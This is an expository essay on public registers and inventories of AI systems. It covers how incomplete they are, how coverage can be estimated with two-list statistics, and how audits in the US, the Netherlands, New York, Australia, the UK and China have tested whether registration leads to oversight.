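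In validation, people who didn't build the model test whether it works. Banks sort models into tiers by importance so they can test the riskiest ones hardest, and SR 11-7 called for some review of every model at least once a year. A supervisor can pick an entry and ask the bank for the validation report, but no public register lets its readers do this.

Britain's equivalent, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. In it, the Bank of England's supervisory arm defined a model more broadly, to include methods with qualitative output. A language model that writes a summary of a borrower's prospects could therefore belong in the inventory. Banks must tier their models by complexity as well as importance.

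On 17 April 2026, American regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI, as the consultancy Patomak explains in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

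A bank could therefore follow the guidance fully while listing the model that scores loans and leaving out the chatbot that explains refusals. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) also quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, as stating that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative tools are still subject to the general risk expectations that apply to everything a bank does. The regulators also plan to ask for comments on how banks use such tools.

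Examiners' questions may lead banks to list their AI tools again. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks and that their umbrella group published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI. In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence" in tasks from credit decisions to customer service. It includes sections on permitted use, risk tiers, suppliers and documentation. Newsroom America reported that the framework is a resource for examiners and sets no new expectations for banks. But a bank that can't list its AI tools will have trouble answering an examiner who works through those sections.

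Any firm's inventory can also miss tools that staff use without approval, often called shadow AI. Security teams look for them in several places:

- Network logs show which company laptops connect to known AI services.
- Sign-in records show which outside apps staff have allowed to read their email or files.
- Expense claims show small monthly subscriptions.
- Scans of the firm's own code find calls to AI companies' models.

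None of these searches finds an employee who photographs a document with her own phone and asks a chatbot about it. They can also miss an AI feature that a supplier has added to software the firm approved years ago, since the traffic still goes to the same address. Asking staff helps if they don't expect to be punished for answering honestly. A firm that bans every unapproved tool and offers no approved one will probably get a list too short to be useful.

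### Numbers that would connect the lists

Suppose a midwife at one of the forty hospitals in the earlier example reports that the maternity chatbot left a patient's allergy out of a summary. An investigator needs to know which other hospitals are at risk, and for that the entries have to refer to each other:

- Incident 9 happened in use 31, summarising notes at one hospital.
- Use 31 runs on version 2.4 of the maternity chatbot.
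- Version 2.4 of the chatbot runs on version 1.1 of a particular model.

The investigator can use the numbers to find the model and every other hospital that uses the same version. If a link is missing, someone has to phone all forty hospitals.

The EU database will link a public authority's use to the provider's system but not to the underlying model, while China's filing numbers link products to models. Neither scheme has a field for incidents in its public entries. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, numbers each incident and names the companies involved, but it relies largely on news stories, which rarely mention a version.

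OMB requires a "Use Case ID" for each American entry and forbids agencies to reuse a retired entry's ID, but it lets them delete the whole ID column from the public file. There is no obvious security reason for this, since an ID like "DOJ-0112" reveals nothing sensitive. Keeping the column would make it much easier to follow a use from one year to the next.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021) required a unique number for each record, so two departments that buy the same product get two unrelated numbers. Readers of the government's online repository, *Algorithmic transparency records*, can filter by organisation, function, region and phase, but not by supplier or model. The form already includes the supplier's company number, so a supplier filter should be easy to add.

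A numbering system also needs a rule for when a changed product gets a new number. Under European medical device law, software needs a new device identifier if a change affects its performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data. A minor revision, such as a bug fix, changes only a second number that identifies the release. AI registers could copy this rule almost unchanged, although suppliers would argue about which model updates are minor.

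A single entry per design is not enough for agents, because thousands of short-lived copies may share one design. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual running instances, with attached information such as the system behind them and its record of incidents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes digital credentials that connect an agent to the person it acts for and the permissions that person gave it.

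Suppose an AI agent presents a credential when it tries to book a hotel room. The hotel's website could check that a real customer had authorised the agent to spend up to €300 and refuse a booking for €900, and the hotel would know whom to contact if the agent made the same booking fifty times. The credential has to carry a cryptographic signature, since anyone can copy a plain number. Such identifiers would mostly appear in activity logs, where an investigator could look up what one copy of the agent did on a given afternoon, and a register would still need an entry for the agent's design.

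People who want to misuse an agent will leave the identifier out, so the scheme depends on websites refusing or limiting agents that don't have one. Identifiers can also reduce privacy. If an agent shows the same one everywhere, the hotel, the pharmacy and the bank can combine what they know about its owner. A different identifier for each website would prevent most of that, but some trusted party would still need to be able to connect them after a serious incident.

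## How to measure what a register is missing

Identifiers help an investigator get from one entry to another, but they can't help find a hospital that never filed one. To estimate how much is missing, someone has to compile a second list by a different method and check how many of its systems are also in the register. Census offices have checked their own counts this way for decades, and biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate fish populations.

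### Counting with two lists

Suppose a country's register lists 200 AI systems. A research team that hasn't looked at the register searches for systems in use and finds 150. The team then compares its results with the register and finds that 30 of its 150 systems are registered.

So the register contains 20 per cent of the systems the team found. If those are typical, it contains about 20 per cent of all systems, and if 200 systems are 20 per cent, there are about 1,000 altogether. Statisticians call this dual-system estimation:

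N = (entries in list 1 × entries in list 2) / matches

N = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000

| | Found by the team | Not found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the register | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Not in the register | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The two lists together name 320 systems, and the other 680 are inferred. The team found only 15 per cent of the systems, but that can be enough because the method depends on the overlap between the lists, not on a thorough search. It needs a fair number of matches, though. The usual formula for sampling error gives a range of about 700 to 1,250 systems with 30 matches, while an estimate based on three would be close to worthless.

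### How the answer goes wrong

The formula assumes that both lists cover the same kind of system over the same period, that every entry is real, and that the team recognises every match. It also assumes that being on one list doesn't change a system's chance of being on the other. Lists of AI systems tend to break all of these assumptions, and some of the resulting errors raise the estimate while others lower it.

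Missed matches make a register look less complete than it is. If a city registers a tool as "Intake Assistant" and the supplier sells it under another name, the team may count it as unregistered. Overlooking 10 of the 30 matches would raise the estimated total to 1,500 and lower estimated coverage to 13 per cent. This is another reason to give entries lasting identifiers.

Dead entries can inflate the estimated total without changing the coverage rate. Suppose 50 of the 200 registered systems are tools that offices dropped years ago, so the team had no chance of finding them in use. Without them, the estimate falls from 1,000 systems to 150 × 150 / 30, or 750, which means the dead entries had inflated it by a third. The coverage rate is 20 per cent either way.

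Independence between the lists is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because a famous company's product is easy for everyone to find. Here are invented numbers for a country with 1,000 systems, half of them from large companies:

| | Actual | In the register | Found by the team | Matches | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 500 | 300 | 200 | 120 | 500 |
| Small companies | 500 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 500 |
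| Everything together | 1,000 | 350 | 250 | 125 | 700 |

A team that applied the formula to all the systems together would estimate a total of 700 and report coverage of 50 per cent, when the true figure is 35 per cent. The estimate is too low because most of the matches are large companies' products, which both lists were likely to include. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the right answer.

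Separate groups don't help with systems that had no chance of being on either list. In the first example, suppose another 1,000 systems run entirely inside companies that never register, sell or mention them. The team would still count 200, 150 and 30 and report 20 per cent coverage, but the true figure would be 10 per cent. Unreleased models that AI developers keep for their own staff are one example of such systems.

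Using more than two lists helps a little, because a statistician can then measure some of the dependence between them. In 2014 Bernard Silverman, the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, used this approach to estimate the number of modern slavery victims in the UK. The lists he compared, from police forces, charities and other bodies, named 2,744 people, and he estimated a total of 10,000 to 13,000. Critics later argued that such estimates vary a good deal with the choice of statistical model. No model can detect victims whom traffickers hid from every organisation that kept a list.

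### The American census of 2020

The US Census Bureau checks its census with a post-enumeration survey. In 2020 its interviewers listed the addresses in a sample of neighbourhoods without using the census's list, and covered about 161,000 homes. The bureau then tried to match each person the interviewers found to a census record. It also took a sample of census records and looked for people it had counted twice or in the wrong place.

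The bureau reported in March 2022 that the census total was 0.24 per cent too low, or about 780,000 people out of 323 million. This error was too small to distinguish from zero, but the results by group were much worse.

| Group | Net error |
|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | 5.64% too low |
| Hispanic residents | 4.99% too low |
| Black residents | 3.30% too low |
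| Children under five | 2.79% too low |
| White residents who are not Hispanic | 1.64% too high |
| Asian residents | 2.62% too high |

The total was nearly right because large errors cancelled out. The bureau estimated that the census had no correct record for 18.8 million people. But it also contained 7.2 million records that shouldn't have been there, mostly duplicates, and 10.9 million people the bureau had added by statistical methods because it lacked proper details for them.

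An AI register that listed 100 chatbots twice and left out 100 tools that score benefit claims could reach a plausible total in the same way. A coverage rate is therefore much more useful when calculated separately for each kind of system and each kind of registrant.

When both lists miss the same people, the estimated undercount is too low, as the figure for young children also shows. The bureau can also estimate the number of small children from birth records, allowing for deaths and migration. That method put the undercount at about 5.4 per cent, nearly twice the survey's figure. Presumably the survey missed many of the same children as the census, such as those who move between relatives' homes, whereas birth records don't depend on reaching anyone at home. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably a supplier's list of its customers, which exists whether or not a customer registers anything.

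### Dutch systems missing from the register

The best-known coverage figure for an AI register comes from *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), a report by the Dutch national auditor, the Algemene Rekenkamer. The auditor asked 70 public bodies, chosen for their effect on citizens and businesses, to list the AI systems they were using and those they had experimented with in the previous five years. All 70 replied, listing 433 systems in total. Only 22 of these, or 5 per cent, were in the national algorithm register.

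In the formula's terms, 22 is the number of matches and 433 is the size of the second list, but the resulting 5 per cent is a poor estimate of coverage because the auditor's list was much wider than the register's scope. It included 167 continuing experiments, 141 systems that bodies had already abandoned and 5 of unknown status, which leaves 120 in use. Coverage of systems in use was therefore at most 18 per cent, which assumes that all 22 registered systems were among those 120. Many of the 120 didn't have to be registered either, and ministries had until the end of 2025 to publish the ones with a significant impact. The 5 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how many bodies were breaking a rule.

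Other features of the audit could make coverage look too good. The Algemene Rekenkamer relied on what the bodies reported and did not check whether their lists were correct or complete. The same bodies write the register's entries, so a system that nobody there recognised as AI would be missing from both the audit and the register. The police and the employee insurance agency accounted for 33 of the 120 systems in use. They may use more AI than other bodies, or they may have searched harder. The audit also excluded military and national security systems, and AI that staff used on their own initiative.

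The bodies classed 30 of the 433 systems as high-risk. The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that the bodies had an incentive to choose a lower class. It found no evidence that they had weighed the risks of more than half of the systems, so many of the lower classifications were poorly supported.

The 5 per cent figure was soon misquoted. Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025), an exchange of letters between the Dutch Senate and the government, contains a question from members of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, who wrote that only 5 per cent of *high-risk* systems were in the register and cited the page with the original figure. That can't be right, since 5 per cent of the 30 high-risk systems would be one and a half. The 22 registered systems might have included most of the high-risk ones or none of them. State secretary Zsolt Szabó did not correct the figure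 when he answered their question about registration.

### Audits that start from the entries

The Dutch government's internal audit of the register's quality and completeness came out in October 2026. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), the auditors examined 37 entries from ten national bodies. The administrative fields were nearly always in order, but two thirds of the entries left the field for impact assessments empty. The field for the considerations behind using an algorithm listed almost only advantages. Outsiders could not understand a third of the entries. Szabó had told the Senate that his ministry checked every entry before publication, so the check can't have been very demanding.

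You can't calculate a coverage rate from a sample of entries, because every algorithm in it is registered by definition. The number of missing algorithms is still unknown, but the auditors learned something about where to look for them. Five of the ten bodies had no process for registering algorithms they had bought from a supplier, and two of them called this a blind spot. It was also not always clear whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should register it, so each could easily leave it to the other.

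Individual omissions do come to light. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (5 December 2026) relayed a report in de Volkskrant about an unregistered algorithm at the Dutch benefits agency. Since 2022 the agency has used it to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and offer them a personal adviser. The algorithm is meant to help these parents, but the national auditor had warned in May 2025 that the agency could use what they told their advisers for other purposes, such as investigating fraud. Colleagues who looked for misuse could read the advisers' notes.

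The government had therefore known about this algorithm for at least a year and a half. The agency was due to finish registering its algorithms in 2026, so the omission may be due to delay rather than concealment. A researcher could have found the gap in an afternoon by comparing the national auditor's published reports with the register.

A zero in a register is hard to interpret. In 2025 the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs counted 19 registered algorithms across ten bodies, but five, including the national statistics office, had none. Those five might have had nothing to register, or they might not have finished looking. The American rule for agencies without AI avoids this ambiguity.

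American auditors have also started from the entries. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the inventories of large civilian agencies. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 uses, only about 200 of them current, and three others had reported none. Fifteen of the 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Some, for example, didn't give a use's stage of development or indicate whether the agency could publish it. GAO compared the inventories with the government's instructions, not with a second list of uses. The three agencies that reported none would have been a sensible place to start such a comparison.

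GAO told the 15 agencies to correct their inventories. Several promised to do so by the end of 2024. Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, but GAO found remaining gaps. OMB has since standardised the fields, which addresses most of the problems GAO found but not any uses that agencies left out.

### New York's two inspections

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of New York City's first two years of enforcing its law on hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook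 or consulted the city's technology office.

Both teams looked at the same companies, so most of the difference probably comes from how carefully they looked. Their findings can't support an estimate of the total number of problems. The formula for such an estimate multiplies the two teams' counts and divides by the number of problems both found. If the city's one problem was among the state's 17, that gives 1 × 17 / 1 = 17, which would mean the state had found everything, but a single match is too little evidence for that. Both teams also worked mainly from what companies had published, so they would both have missed any problem that didn't show up there.

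The reviews also covered only companies that had posted an audit, so they can't show whether employers that publish nothing have a duty to publish, a problem known as null compliance. Complaints from applicants could have provided a second list of employers, but most probably never reached the department. When the state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75 per cent didn't get through to the department. The department has agreed to fix this and, where appropriate, to interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations would be valuable because they don't depend on what a company chose to write.

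The Comptroller has also examined the city's own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still has no complete inventory and relies on agencies to report what they use. The follow-up audit came out on 27 August 2026, and Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023. A separate audit in 2025 found that the state government had no inventory at all.

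The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools, and the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (2026) adds that a record number of agencies contributed. Both statements can be true even if most tools are missing from the list, because nobody can judge coverage from a rising count without an estimate of the total number of tools.

Almost any list would miss one example from the Comptroller's 2023 audit. The city's Buildings Department said that it had no AI policies because it didn't use AI. But The Forum, a local newspaper, reported that the department allowed the inspectors who check the facades of tall buildings to use AI to find defects, in addition to any hands-on inspection. The inspectors did not have to report whether they had used it. The department could truthfully report no AI, and a search of its computers and contracts would find none, even though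 software may have influenced which cracks an inspector noticed.

### Australia's disputed list of filers

Coverage is easier to measure for organisations than for systems, as long as everyone agrees which organisations have to file. Australian government bodies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI since February 2025. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) summarises a study in which Kimberlee Weatherall, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Alexandra Sinclair looked for these statements. Very few bodies had a clear, direct link to their statement, and some statements didn't meet the government's own standard.

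The researchers found no statement for 30 bodies that might have been required to publish one. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, considers all 30 out of scope, so these may not be omissions. Outsiders can't check because there is no explicit list of the bodies that the policy strictly binds. The researchers recommend making one and putting all the statements in one place. This would take very little work and would let anyone calculate the share of bodies that had published, but it wouldn't show whether a statement left out half of a body's AI.

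### Where a second list can come from

Nobody has a list of every AI system in a country, but several partial ones exist already.

| Source | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement records | Tools that public bodies bought | Tools built in-house, free tools, AI added to older software |
| App stores | Consumer apps | Websites and business software |
| Job advertisements | Internal use, if the advert names a tool | Tools that need no specialist staff |
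| Information requests | Unpublished government tools | Tools that officials may withhold or don't know about |
| Incident reports | Tools that failed visibly | Tools that fail quietly or work well |
| Researchers' indexes of agents | Well-known agents | Obscure and internal agents |

Procurement records are the best place to start for government, since they usually name a supplier, a buyer and a date. But they cover only bought tools, and half of the audited Dutch bodies had no process for registering those. A comparison would therefore produce few matches and make the whole register look worse than it is, so the researcher should report the result only as coverage of bought tools. Contract titles such as "digital services" don't identify AI systems, so someone would have to read the underlying documents.

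In China, app stores must check that a public AI service complies with the rules before listing it. Nearly every chatbot in a store should therefore be registered, because the store has rejected the others. This rule gets companies to file, but it also means that app stores can't provide independent evidence of what the register is missing. Searching ordinary websites for chatbots would be a much better test.

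Economists already use job advertisements to measure the spread of AI. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues (2022) used online vacancies to identify American workplaces that were hiring people with AI skills. An advert for a recruiter with experience of a particular screening program would be a useful lead for New York's inspectors, but not proof, because the employer may use the program only to store applications.

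Freedom-of-information requests have helped produce at least one good second list to compare with an official register. In February 2023 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, opened its own register of automated government tools, compiled partly from such requests. It began with more than 40 tools, when the official register held only a handful. But the officials who answer these requests also write the official register's entries. If they don't know that a supplier has added AI to their case-management software, they will leave it out of both their answers and the register.

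Letters to citizens could be another source. In their questions to the government, the Dutch senators described a French law that requires public bodies to tell people when an algorithm has contributed to a decision about them. According to the senators, a decision without that notice is invalid. This gives public bodies a strong reason to include it. A researcher could collect the letters and check whether the algorithms behind the decisions are registered.

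Incident reports and researchers' indexes work better for spot checks than for estimates. The first AI Agent Index, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in 2025, described 67 agents, and a later edition described 30. The number of agents in the world had certainly not halved, so these figures don't belong in the formula. But if a register that should contain such agents lacks several of the best-known ones, it probably covers obscure ones poorly too.

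The closest equivalent of a post-enumeration survey would be to visit offices. A government could pick 50 public offices at random and send a team that hasn't seen their register entries. The team would follow real cases from arrival to decision, list every program that staff used, and only then compare its list with the register. It would find AI features inside older software, and spreadsheets that nobody had thought of as algorithms. Staff could still hide their use of a chatbot on a private phone. Visits cost much more than questionnaires, but a random sample of offices would yield a coverage rate, which more self-reporting can't provide.

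### What unchecked filing lets in

A register can also have excellent coverage and still contain a lot of false information. A British company doesn't exist until Companies House, the national company registrar, registers it, so there are no unregistered companies to find. But for most of the registrar's history, its staff had to accept any properly completed form and had almost no power to question the contents.

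In 2013 the businessman Kevin Brewer showed the problem by registering a company with Vince Cable, the minister responsible for Companies House, as a director without Cable's consent. Brewer later did much the same with other politicians. In 2018 he became the first person convicted of filing false information on the company register. That year the campaign group Global Witness analysed the register's data on who controls British companies and found more than 4,000 owners listed as under the age of two. Many of these were presumably typing errors, but a simple check of the birth date would have caught them.

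Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, the registrar has been able since March 2024 to query suspicious filings, reject them and remove false information. Since November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity, and existing directors had to do so over the next twelve months. These checks should stop people from registering a minister or an invented name. They are less useful against a real person who lends her name to a company that someone else controls, because her passport is genuine.

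The EU's database of high-risk AI systems will start with a similar identity check, which should keep out invented companies. If a real company states in its entry that its hiring tool doesn't rank applicants, the check won't show whether that is true, so someone will have to test the tool.

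## When a register leads to oversight

Whoever tests the tool also needs the power to act on a bad result. Most people who consult a register lack that power, and many people who have it never consult one. For an entry to lead to oversight, its readers therefore usually have to bring it to someone who can make the registrant change what it is doing.

### When publishing a fact changes what people do

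In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied laws that make companies or officials publish information about themselves, such as the fat content of their food. In their account, a successful law creates a cycle in which people learn from the disclosure and act differently, and the discloser notices and improves because their reaction matters to it.

Fung and his colleagues call information "embedded" when it fits into people's routines. One of their examples is the restaurants of Los Angeles County, which since 1998 have had to display an inspection grade of A, B or C at the entrance. Diners see the grade as they decide where to eat, and can easily walk to another restaurant. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores improved and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) reexamined the hospital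 data and attributed the fall mostly to the end of an earlier salmonella outbreak. Even this textbook case is therefore better evidence that grades change what restaurants do than that they keep people healthy.

Registers of government AI can rarely work like restaurant grades, because a benefit claimant can't take her claim to another office the way a diner can choose another restaurant. A closer model is the American law that makes banks publish where they lend for mortgages. When a bank that avoided poor neighbourhoods asked regulators to approve a merger, community groups used the figures to object. The groups had no power over the bank themselves, but the regulators could block the merger.

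### Chemicals, share prices and paper reductions

The US Toxics Release Inventory is the best-studied register that relies on publicity. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law requires factories above a certain size to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, but it doesn't limit the releases.

The first emissions figures came out in June 1989. James Hamilton (1995) found that the shares of 436 companies lost about 0.3 per cent of their value on average on the first day, or $4.1 million per company. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies that reported high emissions. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

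This fits the theory well. Investors read company news every day and can sell within minutes, and managers watch the share price. The neighbours, for whom Congress wrote the law, seem to have reacted less. Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer (2003) found no effect on house prices in Massachusetts.

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in about a decade, but it is less clear how much pollution fell. Factories could estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller (1998) found that many of the large reductions came from changes in reporting, such as a new method of estimation. Lori Bennear (2008) calculated that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts might be due to the reporting threshold. A factory that uses slightly more than 10,000 pounds of a solvent one year and slightly less the next can go from reporting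 a large release to reporting nothing. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) found that government air monitors didn't always show the reductions that factories had claimed.

Some of the reductions were certainly real, and the register probably caused part of them. But it had two advantages that AI registers mostly lack. Pounds of benzene can be added up and ranked, so a reporter could quickly identify the worst polluter in the state. Researchers could also use air monitors to check the reports without asking the factories.

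### The American safeguards and the ways around them

The American inventory of AI has one thing that the toxics register lacks, which is a rule about what happens to the riskiest entries. OMB issued it on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies 365 days to put these safeguards in place for every high-impact use:

- Test the tool before deployment.
- Write an impact assessment, have someone who didn't help develop the tool review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk.
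- Monitor the tool for harm while it is in use.
- Train the staff who operate it.
- Keep suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate.

If a use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. The memo names no penalty for an agency that carries on regardless.

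An agency can lawfully keep a tool without the safeguards in three ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and must renew the waiver every year. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the same officer has certified it. Finally, an official can determine that a use on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact. OMB requires a public summary of each determination and its justification, although OMB's inventory form has no separate field for the summary.

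Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, including summarising clinical data and a voice bot for the call centre, according to Government Executive. Many of the 215 weren't in full use, so the safeguards didn't yet apply to them. When the department updated its list in April 2026, it had to account for 90 deployed high-impact uses.

Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact AI uses across the government initially lacked some of the required information on safeguards.

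### What agencies stopped

The fullest account of the deadline is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters questioned 28 agencies. Homeland Security missed the deadline and posted its updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) examined that update entry by entry.

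| Agency | Retired or moved back | Relabelled or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Four high-impact uses | None reported |
| Labor | Any that fell short, by its own account; none named | None reported |
| State | One high-impact pilot | Two uses with no information on appeals |
| NASA | Any that fell short, by its own account; none named | Independent review of its one high-impact use |
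| Environmental Protection Agency | None reported | One use relabelled, another short of the requirements |
| Energy | None reported | Two uses relabelled |
| Homeland Security | Three high-impact uses retired, one moved back to a pilot | At least two uses relabelled |

In total, agencies retired at least nine high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and at least five uses lost the high-impact label. Nine is a small number next to 445, but some of the tools were important. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people with open immigration cases from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. It also retired a program that scored job applicants' résumés, six months after introducing it.

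It's hard to say how many of these decisions the deadline caused. Labor said it had paused or ended anything below the standard. Homeland Security gave no reason for retiring the Hurricane Score, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score hadn't helped. ICE's hiring was under scrutiny at the time, which might explain the end of the résumé screener. The deadline probably had some influence, both because of the timing and because an agency that has to write an impact assessment for an unpopular tool will probably drop the tool instead.

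A tool's retirement isn't always good news, either. Veterans Affairs had planned a tool called MARS to sort through technical incident reports for risks to patients. According to its 2024 entry, a growing number of reports would make sorting them by hand harder. Nextgov's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reported that the next inventory listed MARS as retired. A reader can't tell whether something better replaced it.

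The relabelling is more worrying. Customs and Border Protection decided that its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" tool was not high-impact, gave no justification, and erased the answers about safeguards that it had already filled in. ICE moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard answers, which had all read "in-progress". A pilot that follows ten months of operation doesn't sound like a program of limited duration, but OMB's test doesn't specify a number of months.

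Homeland Security had relied on its discretion from the start. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the department's January inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. The department had therefore set the presumption aside in 47 per cent of these cases, compared with about a fifth across the government. One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps officers find people to deport. The department reasoned that ELITE only produces cleaned-up address data, which isn't a principal basis for any decision. That seems a very narrow reading, since officers presumably use the addresses to decide where to go.

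Agencies have hardly needed waivers, the most candid of the three routes. The Department of Energy waived the independent review of a Los Alamos document search tool that it doesn't class as high-impact. An agency has to explain a waiver every year, but it usually doesn't have to explain changing a label.

The categories are also changing. OMB's memo presumes that AI for pre-employment screening is high-impact where it is a principal basis for a decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. A résumé screener like the one ICE retired might now return without the high-impact label. The safeguards also need staff, and an agency can report human oversight in its inventory and then lose the people who provide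 it within months. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an Agriculture Department IT official who doubts that the department can keep people checking its AI.

### Readers with a telephone and readers with a mandate

Most of what the public knows about these changes comes from people who compared two versions of a list. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, was able to spot the deleted safeguard answers because the January file was still available. FedScoop's reporters asked each agency what it had done. They could embarrass an agency but had no power to make it answer, and Homeland Security didn't respond before publication.

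How much a register's readers can find also depends on how much the agency wrote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Justice Department's inventory describes the output of one FBI tool only as "text".

Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app, shows both the usefulness and the limits of an inventory entry. After the news site 404 Media revealed the app in 2025, Democrats in Congress asked whether anyone had tested it before agents used it on the street. The January inventory gave part of an answer, showing that ICE had been using the app since May 2025 without a finished impact assessment, a fail-safe or an appeal process. The entry, as quoted by the trade news outlet MeriTalk, also said that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models" behind the app. A lawyer or a committee chair could use that admission. But the app was still in use after the April deadline, and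 the members who had asked about testing were in the minority and couldn't order ICE to stop.

An inspector general, who investigates an agency from inside it and also reports to Congress, has a stronger position. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a September 2026 inspector general's report on AI at the Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms. The agency's inventory didn't include a pilot it was running to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent.

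The text of OMB's guidance favored the inspector general, because its list of purposes presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. A pilot can be exempt from the safeguards, but it must still be listed. The agency accepted all six recommendations, including a process for collecting every use and a better way to identify the high-impact ones. The inspector general will close them only on evidence that the agency has carried them out. This is the closest the American record comes to a complete cycle of oversight. It began with a missing entry, noticed by an inspector general who could question the agency directly.

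### British records and the people they are for

Britain's Government Digital Service lists among its achievements for March 2026 an evaluation of how well the government's algorithmic transparency records increase public understanding and trust. It says the evaluation "provided insights" but not what they were, and it doesn't appear to have published any results. The method, as described, was to analyse the published records, which could show whether they are clear but not whether people understand or trust them. Finding that out would require asking people.

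The government had consulted the public once before it launched the standard. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports on 32 members of the public who spent about a month discussing algorithms in parking enforcement, recruitment and policing. They wanted every kind of information to be public in principle, but said they would rarely look at it unless they had a problem with a decision themselves. They expected journalists and researchers to read it for them. BritainThinks concluded that records alone were unlikely to have much effect on public knowledge or trust, and that a sign, a letter or a local announcement would do more.

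Thirty-two people are too few to give meaningful percentages, and the researchers didn't claim otherwise. But the finding is what Fung and his colleagues would predict, because a letter about a benefit claim is already part of the claimant's routine, unlike a government website of algorithm records. The standard's designers adopted the idea of two tiers of detail but left out the letter.

The 2020 exam results in England show how quickly people react when information reaches them in a letter. With schools closed by the pandemic, the exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted, and lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades. It published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, which probably few students read. They didn't need to, because each could compare their grade with the one their teacher had expected, and had a university place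 that depended on it. The government abandoned the algorithm within four days. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that sharing information earlier could have reduced some of the harm in such cases. Earlier publication might have helped here if someone with a reason to test the method had seen it in June.

### Outsiders map China's industry

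China's filings have been useful to foreign investors and analysts, though the regulator almost certainly didn't have them in mind. They had little idea how many companies in China were building generative AI until Trivium China put the public records into one spreadsheet in April 2025. Trivium estimated that about 22 per cent of the tools belonged to organisations with ties to the state, and that foreign companies had registered only 0.5 per cent.

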